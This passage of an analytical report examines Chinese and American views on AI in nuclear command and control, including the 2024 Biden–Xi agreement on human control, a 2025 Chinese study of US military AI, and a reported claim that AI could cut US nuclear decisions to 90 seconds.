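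Chinese news coverage is harder to judge. Searches for Cotton's Chinese name (科顿) together with the terms for US Strategic Command (美战略司令部), nuclear command (核指挥) and AI (人工智能) return mostly English-language pages. The results do not show whether Xinhua, *PLA Daily* or Chinese commentators reported the Omaha speech, or whether any reports included his statement that AI must never make the decision. There is therefore no good basis for saying that Chinese media hid that statement or that they reported it fairly.

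### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes in Lima, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the White House readout quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, both leaders saw a need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this.

Chinese scholars also report the agreement, but in broader terms. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) describes a consensus that nuclear weapons should always be under human control, and calls this a clear red line for the militarization of AI. Human control of the weapons would cover much more than human control of the decision to use them, since it could include warning, targeting and the transmission of orders. But a university center's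 commentary cannot expand a president's commitment, so both governments should be held to the narrower wording.

The difference from the earlier texts is easiest to see if one divides a nuclear decision into its stages.

| Text | Information and advice before the decision | The decision itself | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered by implication | Covered |
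| Seoul blueprint, September 2024, not backed by China | Covered | Covered by implication | Covered |
| Biden–Xi agreement, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |

A country could let software classify a radar track as an attack, work out a response, present it as the only option and transmit the order once a leader said yes. It could then argue that it had kept to the Lima wording because a human had made the decision. Under the 2022 formula, it would also have to show that people had controlled the assessment and the transmission. The Lima text does not define "human control" either, so it does not rule out a decision by a leader who has two minutes and no independent source of information.

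In a commentary for RSIS, the Singapore school where Harjani works, Mennesson and Harjani also distinguish the decision to use nuclear weapons from the rest of the command system. They write that both countries have been exploring AI in NC3 and that it would be unrealistic to expect them to agree on limits there. They stress that Lima produced a political declaration, not a treaty. Neither country agreed to inspections or data exchanges that would let the other check its compliance.

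The agreement also doesn't cover the use of AI that most worries Chinese strategists, finding mobile launchers and submarines. Washington knew of the problem by mid-2024 because a congressional commission had heard testimony on it, as The Washington Times reported in June. A Chinese analyst could therefore welcome the agreement Xi made in Lima and still consider American AI as dangerous as before.

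### Why China agreed

No Chinese official is known to have explained the change between May and November. The change is less puzzling if China had been reluctant to hold talks rather than to accept human control. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported resistance to engaging in nuclear arms talks at all, and apart from the paraphrase of Chhabra there is little evidence that China ever resisted human control. Most Chinese experts who had written on the subject already thought that humans should make the final decision.

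The wording probably mattered a good deal. China stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, which covered everything from informing the decision to executing it, but two months later it accepted a text that covered only the decision itself. One would expect this from a government that was willing to rule out letting a machine launch missiles but wanted to remain free to use AI in warning and planning. Sun argues similarly in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that both sides should consider its benefits, so they need to find red lines that both can accept. However, the comparison with Seoul does not isolate the effect of the wording, because the blueprint contained much else that China might have disliked and came out of a multilateral process that China did not lead.

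China may also have cared about how the commitment was made. Dean had asked it to follow an American example, which would have meant conceding that Washington was the more responsible nuclear power. Bell had praised the three Western powers' conduct as a "striking contrast" to that of Russia and China. In Lima, by contrast, Xi and Biden affirmed the principle together. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the differences between the two situations, not from anything Chinese officials have said.

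Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the groundwork for the agreement to five years of unofficial discussions between American and Chinese experts, which Brookings convened. Xiao and colleagues, whose centre at Tsinghua was the Chinese host, date the first session to October 2019 and count 14 by June 2026. These meetings could well have given both governments a formula that their experts had already examined. They do not explain the timing, because they had been going on for more than four years when Dean made his call and nothing happened. Both hosts also have an interest in the project's success.

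The political calendar explains the timing better. Lima was probably Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, and both sides had reason to want an agreement from it. The principle did not require China to disclose anything about its forces or limit their growth. It also required little of the United States, since Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised more.

China agreed to human control even though Washington conceded neither no first use nor cuts in the American stockpile, which is evidence against the idea that China was holding out for those concessions. Either Beijing dropped the condition or it had never applied it to this promise. Shanahan sees the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus that AI must not replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. The evidence supports him on authorization, but China has not promised human control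 over carrying out the order, as the United States, Britain and France did in 2022.

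## A 2025 Chinese study of AI in US nuclear forces

*The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) is probably the fullest Chinese academic case that American military AI makes nuclear war more likely. It appeared in *Global Review*, a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, four months after the Lima meeting. Ding Yi is an assistant researcher at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao is an associate professor at Fudan University. They argue that the United States is pushing AI into its weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony, and is letting it spread from conventional forces to nuclear ones.

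A Shanghai city grant for research on AI in the American nuclear field funded the work, which may be why the two scholars never compare American systems with Russian or Chinese ones. The article is evidence of their own views, though foreign readers sometimes take it as evidence of Beijing's. Yuan's 2026 policy brief, *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites it while describing Beijing's view of American military AI. The English abstract is also a little harsher than the original. It describes Washington as "aggressively" advancing AI, but the Chinese word, *dali*, is closer to "vigorously".

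### Sorting the American systems

Ding and Jiang sort American military AI by stage of the OODA loop, a model of combat in which a commander observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. They treat orienting and deciding as one stage. Their conventional examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to analyse video with software, and a University of Missouri team that trained a model to find suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. They then look for the same kinds of tools in nuclear forces. The table lists their main nuclear examples, with the dates of the sources they cite.

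| Stage | Example | Date of source | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Stealth drones drop hidden sensors to track mobile launchers | 2015 | Software fuses the data |
| Observing | Secret projects to predict missile launches | 2018 | Central |
| Orienting and deciding | General Hyten's remark on the next NC3 system | 2018 | Expected in future |
| Orienting and deciding | Global Information Dominance Experiments | 2021 | Central, but the trials did not concern nuclear command |
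| Orienting and deciding | Upgrade of the Strategic Automated Command and Control System | 2013, 2020 | None mentioned |
| Acting | New warhead components | 2021 | None described |
| Acting | F-16 that flew a mock air battle under AI control | 2024 | Central, in a conventional exercise |
| Acting | B-21 bomber | 2023, 2024 | Some autonomy, possible uncrewed version |

The evidence is strongest for the observing stage. The 2018 item is a Reuters report about a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles. A country with mobile launchers would fear such a programme. The drone example comes from an older academic article by two American scholars, published two years before Project Maven began.

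The paper's case is much weaker for the acting stage. The two scholars say the new warhead components help a warhead recognize the right codes and signals and detonate at a better moment, but nothing in that description requires AI. They also say they cannot rule out a nuclear strike by a B-21 with nobody aboard, because the bomber can carry nuclear weapons and the Air Force plans an uncrewed version. They offer no evidence that anyone intends such a strike, and a bomber without a crew could still have a human controller.

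### The evidence on nuclear command

The article's case that AI is entering the command system itself relies mainly on Hyten's remark, the experiments and the upgrade. All three are weaker evidence than they appear to be in the article.

In April 2018, General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs his requirements for the next NC3 system when a reporter asked how AI would affect it. According to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM's Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*, he answered, "I think AI can play an important part," but immediately insisted on keeping humans in the loop at critical points. "There can be no mistakes and somebody has to check," he said. Ding and Jiang write that Hyten believes AI *will* play an important role, and they omit the second half of his answer. They also call him STRATCOM's commander without giving a date, although Cotton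 held the post when their article came out. Four pages later, they do acknowledge that American policy requires a human in the loop.

They do not cite Cotton, which is odd because his Omaha speech was more recent and more specific than Hyten's remark and would have helped their argument. They had time to include it, since they cite a Foreign Ministry text from 17 November 2024, almost three weeks after the speech. They may have missed Cotton's speech or thought Hyten's remark was enough. Their article responds to American nuclear AI in general, so it cannot show how Chinese scholars received Cotton's words.

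In the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), American commands pooled their data and used machine learning to spot changes that might deserve a commander's attention. Ding and Jiang write that the experiments involved predicting the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. They cite a *Times* report by Michael Evans, who posted an account titled *US artificial intelligence experiment to predict enemy's next move* (2021) on his own site the same day. In that account, General Glen VanHerck, who led Northern Command and NORAD, says a machine can now detect such things as the number of cars in a parking lot, a submarine preparing to leave or a missile about to launch, but he does not mention nuclear warheads.

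The scenario was much more mundane. The US Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) describes the third experiment, in July 2021, as largely about logistics when an opponent threatens a supply route such as the Panama Canal. In *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), VanHerck says that "humans still make all the decisions". But a Chinese analyst has reason to worry about software that can detect when a submarine is getting ready to sail, because it could help an attacker as well as a defender. GIDE therefore provides evidence about finding targets but little about nuclear command.

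The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) carries emergency orders from STRATCOM to the bombers and land-based missiles. Ding and Jiang write that the US military has upgraded it with modern data storage and memory, which greatly improves the retrieval and checking of key data. They cite two sources, neither of which mentions AI. Their wording is close to a translation of the first, a May 2013 Airforce Technology report on a $6.1 million contract for nine months' work. The second, a 2020 Air Force article by Oakes titled *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, describes a new data centre for the system, whose IBM mainframe had run in the same place for more than 40 years.

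Other accounts show how far SACCS was from AI. GAO's *Information Technology*, a 2016 report by US government auditors, found that it still ran on a 1970s computer and used 8-inch floppy disks, three years after the contract for modern storage. *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, by Insinna, reports that the Air Force got rid of the disks only in June 2019. The officer in charge told Insinna that the system's age kept it safe: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address."

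The Air Force now plans to replace SACCS with a system that has an IP address. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of the 2026 budget request, lists a move to internet protocol, better cybersecurity and the replacement of parts nobody can repair any longer. It does not mention AI, though a modern network would presumably make AI tools easier to add later.

Ding and Jiang put an accurate sentence about SACCS data storage into a paragraph about AI in nuclear command, leaving readers to infer that SACCS uses AI, though they never claim this. Their broader claim, that AI is moving into American NC3, is probably right. STRATCOM has said that it wants AI decision support, and NORAD already uses Pathfinder. But the sources they cite do little to establish that claim.

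### The incentive to strike first

The two scholars use "strategic stability" in the narrow sense. They find the broader Chinese usage, which also covers trade, political trust and exchanges between peoples, too loose.

Ding and Jiang begin their argument about crisis stability with the balance between offence and defence. AI would make American delivery systems faster, more accurate and able to stay in action longer. AI-assisted reconnaissance would make China's missile bases and ballistic-missile submarines easier to find and destroy. For defence, the US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to tracking and identifying targets, and Pathfinder is analysing data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars across northern North America. If the United States could destroy more Chinese missiles before launch and intercept more of those that survived, it would risk less by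 striking first. Ding and Jiang conclude that nuclear war would become more likely.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, especially for a small arsenal, but the conclusion depends on how many Chinese warheads would get through, which the two scholars do not estimate. A drop in expected retaliation from 60 warheads to 40 would hardly tempt an American president to strike first. The danger comes when the expected number approaches zero, or when leaders on either side believe it has.

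Some of Ding and Jiang's examples also don't bear on that number. One is a drone tanker that refuelled a carrier fighter in 2021. Pathfinder is a real advance, since nobody used to analyse about 98 per cent of the radar data, according to VanHerck's briefing. But they write that it has been shown to track small drones, and that bombers and cruise missiles come next. Chinese retaliation would come mostly from ballistic missiles, so the Missile Defense Agency's work is more relevant.

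Other Chinese writers doubt that AI would expose the arsenal so badly. Ding and Jiang do not answer a 2020 objection, described in China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, that drones with conventional explosives are ineffective against hardened silos and that launchers in mountain caves and submarines in the open ocean remain hard to hunt.

The study also discusses only an American temptation to strike first, although the weaker side in a crisis may be tempted too. A Chinese scholar could hardly say this about Beijing, given China's no-first-use policy, but without it the study covers only half of the danger. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology come closer to admitting that the weaker side may be tempted. According to China Brief, they think AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that the pressure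 to use the weapons would rise, especially in a country that launches on warning.

### Why human control might be nominal

The second danger is that a crisis escalates by mistake. Ding and Jiang cite the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop, but argue that the human's final decision will "inevitably" depend on the AI's conclusions because of time pressure and misplaced trust.

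The two scholars argue that commanders in a nuclear crisis would have very little time, far too much information and a catastrophe to avoid, so they might hand part of the decision to software that stays calm and sorts the data. In support, the scholars cite a claim that a university team cut decision time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. On trust, they argue that people resent betrayal by other people more than failure by a machine. Following the American psychologist Patricia Hardré, they add that users accept a system's output without checking it, underestimate its hidden risks and assume that an old system's safety checks still operate in the new one.

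Ding and Jiang's main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. Its operators told reporters that they did little except approve its choices. This is good evidence that a human in the loop can become a formality, but it is less clear how far it applies to nuclear weapons. Lavender's operators approved targets routinely, whereas a nuclear warning would go to several senior people who all know that it could be false. In the interview that Ding and Jiang cite, Hyten told Breaking Defense that his first thought on any missile alert is, "is it valid?"

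Their point about old safety checks seems stronger than the Lavender example, though they do not develop it. If new software merges the data from the two required kinds of sensor before anyone sees them, officers may mistake one calculation for two confirmations. Even officers as sceptical as Hyten could make this mistake.

The two scholars also argue against a weaker promise than the one Washington made. In their footnote, they define the promise as requiring a human to confirm any decision to launch. The American promise also covers informing the president, the stage at which they expect AI to take over. They are right, though, that a promise of this kind is hard to keep.

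If human control did become nominal, Ding and Jiang expect escalation to come about in four ways:

- There are few data on nuclear crises to train a model on, so it could misread a tense situation.
- Some bases and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and AI may not be able to tell a conventional attack on them from an attempt to destroy the nuclear force.
- An enemy could feed the system forged radar signals or disinformation.
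- American developers could build the hostility of the rivalry with China into a model, which would then lean towards aggressive advice.

The study cites no sources for any of these concerns. The first and third are common in the Chinese literature, according to China Brief, and need little defence. The fourth is more speculative because it assumes that developers' political attitudes would influence the model and that this influence would remain after testing.

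A reporter raised a similar concern with VanHerck in 2021, asking whether large amounts of data, read through a biased view of an adversary, could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He replied that the effect is "exactly the opposite". Commanders escalate when information reaches them late, he said, and earlier warning lets them pick up the phone or move forces as a deterrent. His answer doesn't address bias. If the software is wrong about the other side's intentions, getting its conclusion days earlier gives everyone more time to act on the mistake or discover it.

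### How an arms race would follow

Ding and Jiang begin their argument about arms race stability with the claim that American upgrades force China to make up its shortfalls. They point to the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads, to the DF-17 hypersonic missile, and to China's efforts to hide its retaliatory forces.

The DF-41 missile's dates do not fit an arms race over AI. The study cites a Chinese state television report from November 2017, which said that the missile's test flights had never failed. Project Maven, which the study treats as the point when American military AI sped up, was then seven months old, and China must have been developing the missile for years by then. AI could not have started the programme, though American missile defence and reconnaissance may well have driven it.

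More surprisingly, Ding and Jiang admit in their passage on countermeasures that China is developing new kinds of forces to weaken an opponent's nuclear-related surveillance, its command, control and communications, and its ability to carry out nuclear strikes. They list progress in anti-submarine warfare, drones, electronic warfare and lasers, and present all this as a response to American pressure. An American planner would see a threat to US nuclear command and to the submarines that carry much of the US deterrent, and could use the two scholars' theory to justify a response.

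The study next blames commercial developers. It argues that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas companies lead in AI, and that arms control is harder when more parties are involved. It adds that firms will sell widely to recover their costs, which will spread the technology. This is a reasonable account of why AI is difficult to control, but it applies to Chinese companies as much as to American ones. One of the three news reports the study cites as evidence of the Pentagon's close ties with technology firms is about Google deciding to drop a Pentagon contract after its employees objected.

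The study's last mechanism, opacity, is the most persuasive of the three. States build weapons in response to the threat they perceive, so exaggerated fears produce unnecessary weapons. States usually ease these fears by showing that their intentions are defensive and by letting the other side inspect their hardware. AI undermines both remedies. Nobody can fully explain how a complex model reaches its conclusions, and the same drone or missile-defence system can serve attack and defence. Military software is also harder to inspect than silos, which can be counted, because it can sit in an ordinary data centre and change within weeks.

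Ding and Jiang go too far when they add that AI systems, because engineers design them for "robustness", may conceal their intentions from inspectors. Their own footnote defines robustness as the ability to keep working properly under pressure, which has nothing to do with concealment. They also present the problem only as an increase in American opacity, though an American inspector would have just as much trouble with Chinese software.

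### The advice to Beijing

Ding and Jiang want China to catch up. They recommend better chips, networks, data storage and algorithms, and using AI to improve China's own warning and command systems. They say this would improve crisis stability by allowing more time for decisions, making analysis more accurate, and reducing misjudgments caused by haste, bad information or technical faults.

American officials say almost the same about their own systems. VanHerck said in his briefing that seeing an opponent's moves days ahead "creates decision space". According to China Brief, other Chinese experts have also argued that AI could screen out false warnings, giving leaders more time. But seven pages before their recommendation, Ding and Jiang argued that AI in American nuclear command would reduce human control to a formality.

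The study does not try to reconcile the two positions. Part of the difference is defensible because China's arsenal is much smaller. Better American reconnaissance might endanger China's ability to retaliate, while better Chinese warning would hardly endanger America's. This justifies different views about finding targets, but not about over-trust, scarce data or forged signals, which would cause the same problems for a Chinese officer using the software. If good procedures could keep a Chinese commander in control, they could presumably do the same for an American one.

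Ding and Jiang suggest that China consider urging all nuclear-armed states to give up launch on warning, because a false alarm or technical fault could cause an accidental launch. This is good advice and fits no first use, but a longer decision window matters most to a government that may launch before the missiles land. One that intends to absorb the attack and then retaliate needs warning mainly to move its launchers and protect its leaders. According to China Brief, the US Defense Department believes that China is building its early-warning sensors partly to have the option of launching on warning. Ding and Jiang do not say whether their proposal would require China to give up that option.

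The study proposes international rules requiring humans to supervise any AI in nuclear weapons systems and a human operator to check and approve every critical decision. These rules would go further than Xi's commitment in Lima. One stated motive is that leading the rule-making would help China restrain the American pursuit of absolute military advantage. That motive gives American negotiators a reason to examine the wording closely, though it does not make the rules bad.

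Ding and Jiang's proposals for joint US-Chinese steps are the most practical part of their article. Citing the Lima summit, they call for a joint commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, with several layers of human supervision in any launch decision. Extra layers would help only if the people in them had independent information, which Ding and Jiang do not discuss. They also want both sides to test relevant systems rigorously, avoid immature technology and promise not to attack each other's nuclear AI systems. China would find that promise hard to reconcile with the forces they say it is building against an opponent's nuclear command. Jiang returned to shared risks in a 2026 policy brief.

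Finally, they recommend better crisis hotlines and advance notice of sensitive military actions, similar to American proposals that China had not substantively answered in 2024.

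## The claim that AI could cut US nuclear decisions to 90 seconds

On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military, by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent. Other news outlets quickly picked up one claim in it, by two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes them as saying that the United States could compress its nuclear decision-making "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". If they are right, the American promise of human control means very little, because nobody can weigh a decision about nuclear war in that time.

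### Where the number comes from

News reports about the review do not give the researchers' names, the journal or the date of publication, and searches in Chinese and English do not turn up the Chinese original. So it is unclear how the two researchers arrived at 90 seconds.

The 90-second figure is probably a projection, as the word "could" suggests. Measuring the real process would have required results from American nuclear command exercises, which are secret. The figure may come from estimates of how long each step would take with better software, or from a Western article, since other Chinese writers on this subject have taken arguments from such articles. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) contains a fuller version of the sentence, which credits "AI and other technologies" rather than AI alone.

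The starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes is also puzzling because it matches the usual estimates of missile flight times to the United States, about 15 minutes from a nearby submarine and 30 from Russia. If the researchers took it from those estimates, their figure for the "traditional" process is the time available before the missiles land, which software cannot change.

The president's share of that time is already much shorter, under 10 minutes on some estimates. QOSHE's *When it comes to nukes and AI* (2025), a reposted Vox article by Joshua Keating, puts it at two or three minutes at most. A cut to 90 seconds would be drastic if it covered everything from the first detection to the launch order, but much less so if it covered only the president's choice. The quoted sentence could mean either, though the word "process" fits the first reading better.

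The claim has also expanded as others have repeated it. Two researchers thought the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decisions to 90 seconds, but Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر* (2026) ("Beijing sounds the alarm"), a report in an Emirati newspaper, presents the cut as something already happening to everyone. The report ends by citing unnamed observers who consider it part of the gravest test of world security since the Cuban missile crisis.

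Noude is more careful, pointing out that the review reports fears and forecasts and contains no official statement from Beijing. The claim has some institutional weight because of the Academy's name, but it is still the view of two people.

### The fear for China's missiles

The 90-second claim is part of a wider worry, found in the studies Buckley read, that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for those missiles to survive. According to Al Bayan, he also warned that Washington might become able to strike as soon as it detected a missile moving. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the concern.

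The Times, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that China has about 620 warheads. The United States has around 1,800 deployed, not counting those in storage. China has tried to protect its force by spreading it out. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine.

Better AI search software would mainly threaten mobile launchers and submarines, because American analysts already know where the fixed silos are. Noude notes that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones.

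Noude reports the newspaper's view that the fear could still make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. The review also covers Chinese work on AI for the country's own missiles, so Chinese researchers are working on the technology as well as worrying about it.

### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds

The 90-second claim resembles one in the 2025 article by Ding and Jiang, who write that a Carnegie Mellon University team used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They add that the US military works closely with the team and supports its research. Both statements appear in a passage about the pace of modern war, and the same paragraph then describes commanders in a nuclear crisis.

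Their footnote cites an October 2020 article in the magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology. Aviation Week's online report *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* has almost the same sentence and describes what the team did. The work was part of Project Convergence, an Army experiment that brought more than 500 people to the Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for six weeks. Carnegie Mellon staff sat beside Army personnel and helped make 34 new technologies work together, while software engineers rewrote code on site.

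The experiment had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* describes it as groundwork for using AI in "brigade-sized formations and below", which means units of a few thousand soldiers at most. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) explains how one of the engagements worked:

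1. Satellites in low orbit took pictures of the battlefield and sent them to a ground station in Washington state.
2. A program called Prometheus combined the data and identified targets.
3. The targets appeared on a digital map that operators in the field were using.
4. Another program, FIRESTORM, compared the terrain, the distances and the available weapons, and recommended a long-range cannon.
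5. Operators approved the recommendation, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away.

The 20 minutes and 20 seconds are both times from collecting sensor data to the order to fire. Army officials said the result depended on the quality of the network and the number of links the data had to cross. Much of the time was saved on the work between human decisions. For example, FIRESTORM kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators would otherwise have had to do by telephone.

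A person still approved each shot. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the project, said the technology to remove the human existed but the Army would not do so. A drone missed its target after losing its communications link, and Coffman called the target-recognition software "brittle". The starting figure also varies. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, an Army speaker says that soldiers in training take an average of about 14 minutes from seeing a target to hitting it, and that the 2021 experiment cut this to seconds.

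Approving a cannon shot at a vehicle on a test range is very different from deciding whether to start or join a nuclear war, so Ding and Jiang's figure is very weak evidence about presidential decisions. It is better evidence about finding targets. The satellites at Yuma were searching for anti-aircraft missile launchers, and a Chinese planner could easily imagine the same chain of software being used to find nuclear missile launchers. The test was much easier than a real search would be, though, because the Army had placed the targets on its own range and nobody was seriously trying to hide them.

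The two researchers at the Academy may have had such experiments in mind, but they do not seem to have simply copied the ratio. Yuma's sixtyfold cut would reduce 15 to 30 minutes to 15 to 30 seconds, while reaching 90 seconds requires a cut by a factor of only 10 to 20.

### A timeline with assumed numbers

The following example uses numbers assumed for easy arithmetic to show what faster analysis can and cannot do. Sensors detect an attack 25 minutes before the missiles land. Officers need 10 minutes to analyse the warning and prepare options, and the forces need the last 5 minutes to receive the order and launch. That leaves the president and advisers 10 minutes to deliberate. New software then cuts the analysis to 1 minute.

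| Case | Analysis | Deliberation | Order goes out | Minutes to spare after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new software | 10 min | 10 min | Minute 20 | 0 |
| President gets the saved time | 1 min | 19 min | Minute 20 | 0 |
| Commanders act sooner | 1 min | 10 min | Minute 11 | 9 |
| 90-second process | 1 min | 30 sec | Minute 1.5 | 18.5 |

The same software can lead to any of the outcomes in the last three rows. If the president gets the nine minutes, deliberation time nearly doubles and the order goes out no earlier than before. If commanders use the nine minutes to act sooner, the president still has ten minutes, but there is less time to discover that the warning was false.

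The 90-second process would require cutting deliberation from ten minutes to 30 seconds, as well as speeding up analysis. Even if analysis took no time, the president would have only 90 seconds. Software does not make this limit necessary. Someone would have to decide to give the president less time, or the president would have to approve whatever appeared on the screen.

Launching early would also gain the United States little in this example. The incoming missiles land at minute 25 in every row, and an order at minute 20 saves as many American missiles as an order at minute 11. Commanders might still want to keep a few minutes in reserve, in case an attack cut their communications or a missile from a nearby submarine arrived first, but that would not require them to decide in 90 seconds.

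### What the researchers assume

The two researchers expect the whole process to get shorter, so they assume that Americans would use the saved time to act sooner. According to Al Bayan, they also argue that Chinese leaders would have to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of their whole arsenal, because American algorithms can combine data from satellites, radars and other sensors in fractions of a second. The newspaper mixes reporting with its own commentary, so the researchers may not have made this second argument themselves.

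The 90-second claim could be right about a response to an attack only if the United States changed how it handles warnings. It now waits until two independent kinds of sensor have detected the attack, and ground radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon. An order within 90 seconds of the first detection would usually have to rely on satellites alone. The emergency conference with the president's advisers would also have to be dropped or become a formality. The claim would be easier to believe if the 90 seconds started only after both kinds of sensor had confirmed the attack, but most of the "traditional" 15 to 30 minutes could already have passed by then.

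The researchers have a stronger case if they mean an American first strike on mobile launchers, where a faster decision directly helps the attacker. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that the United States takes 25 minutes to decide after sighting a launcher, and its missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. A launcher that parks for half an hour will have left before the missile lands at minute 40. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the missile lands after 16.5 minutes, and the launcher may still be there.

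But a president would be very unlikely to decide to start a nuclear war within 90 seconds of a satellite spotting one mobile launcher. An attempt to disarm China would have to hit hundreds of silos, as well as the launchers and submarines, at nearly the same time, and the president would probably have considered it for some time beforehand. Shanahan similarly distinguishes launch on warning, which may leave a president only minutes, from other situations that leave days or weeks.

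The 90-second figure makes most sense as the time commanders would need to update targets after the president has already decided to attack, so it would not include the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Army timed something close to this at Yuma. There is no public evidence that the United States plans to fight a nuclear war this way, but a Chinese military researcher has a professional reason to consider the possibility.

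### The best replies

American officials can answer that they want speed in order to give the president more time to decide, since General Cotton spoke of providing options sooner rather than rushing the choice. Ding and Jiang accept the same reasoning when they recommend better warning systems for China.

The researchers could reply that nothing guarantees the president will get the saved minutes, and the language of some American officers could add to that concern. The officials in TWZ's report say that humans must be in the loop "or at least on the loop". A human *on* the loop supervises a process and can stop it, but the process does not wait for approval at every step, so it can run much faster. The same officials rule out letting a machine decide alone, but the work before the decision could run this way.

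In the example above, nineteen minutes of deliberation would not help the president much if every adviser were looking at the same mistaken assessment. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that human operators may have too little time or information to challenge a wrong AI output. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

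AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, by the defence analyst Peter W. Singer, reaches a similar conclusion. Singer thinks governments are unlikely ever to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but he expects AI to make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. This argument, which doesn't depend on the 90-second figure, is probably the best version of the Chinese researchers' concern.

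Neither side has much evidence about what would happen in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) concludes that assumptions about shorter decision times and greater stability remain untested, and that the American system is not ready to adopt AI rapidly. A useful test would give teams of officers faster software in a simulated crisis, include some false warnings, and record whether the teams used the time saved to check the warnings.

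If the United States could decide to launch in 90 seconds, Chinese leaders could lose the period before a launch when they might notice American preparations, move their own launchers or telephone Washington. They would still have as long as before to detect and respond to American missiles after launch, because the missiles would fly no faster. A Chinese leader who expected to lose the period before launch would have a reason to disperse launchers early in a crisis and keep some missiles ready to fire on warning. American sensors would pick up both steps, and American officers would then have to judge, perhaps with the help of AI, whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to use them.

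## Chinese scholars who see a shared risk

Ding and Jiang's article and the 90-second claim both start from American programmes. Some Chinese scholars instead trace the danger to the technology, or to a rivalry that both countries sustain. Jiang did so in 2026, when he wrote about AI and nuclear weapons for foreign readers and put much less of the blame on Washington than in his article with Ding.

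### Articles about American strategy

Liu Shengxiang is a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, and Li Zhihao is a doctoral student there. In their 2024 *Global Review* article, *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The trend towards AI in US military strategy and its effects"), they argue that since 2017 the United States has reshaped its military strategy around AI to win its contest with other great powers. They attribute the American effort to a new technological revolution, a shrinking military lead, and an old American belief that technology wins wars. Most of the article lists Pentagon strategies, offices, budgets and alliances. Its tone is often neutral and occasionally admiring, as when they write that precision strikes allow the United States to achieve military goals with almost no civilian deaths.

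Liu and Li focus on one side, but their explanation of the danger applies to all great powers. These powers cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they assume the worst. Each invests in military AI to protect itself, and all of them end up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. In Liu and Li's version, the United States moves first and others follow, but the dilemma requires at least two governments, and China's response is part of it.

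Liu and Li give nuclear deterrence about half a page. They offer three reasons why AI could upset the balance in which each nuclear power can destroy the other:

- A surprise attack with autonomous weapons might be impossible to trace, so the victim would not know whom to punish.
- New technology makes existing attacks deadlier and adds new kinds, and attackers who expect to stay anonymous will attack more often.
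- The winner of the technology race may take everything, so nobody dares to slow down.

The first two reasons apply better to drones and cyberattacks than to a nuclear first strike, because an attack big enough to destroy China's missile force could hardly be anonymous. None of the three reasons is specific to the United States. The two scholars do not discuss how American officers warn of an attack, advise the president or send orders. They also wrote before General Cotton's 2024 remarks.

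Part of their nuclear argument also comes from the United States. They support their second reason by citing a Chinese article about a report by RAND, an American research organization. Their warning that rivalry and AI together make nuclear war more likely comes from a 2023 report by the Center for a New American Security.

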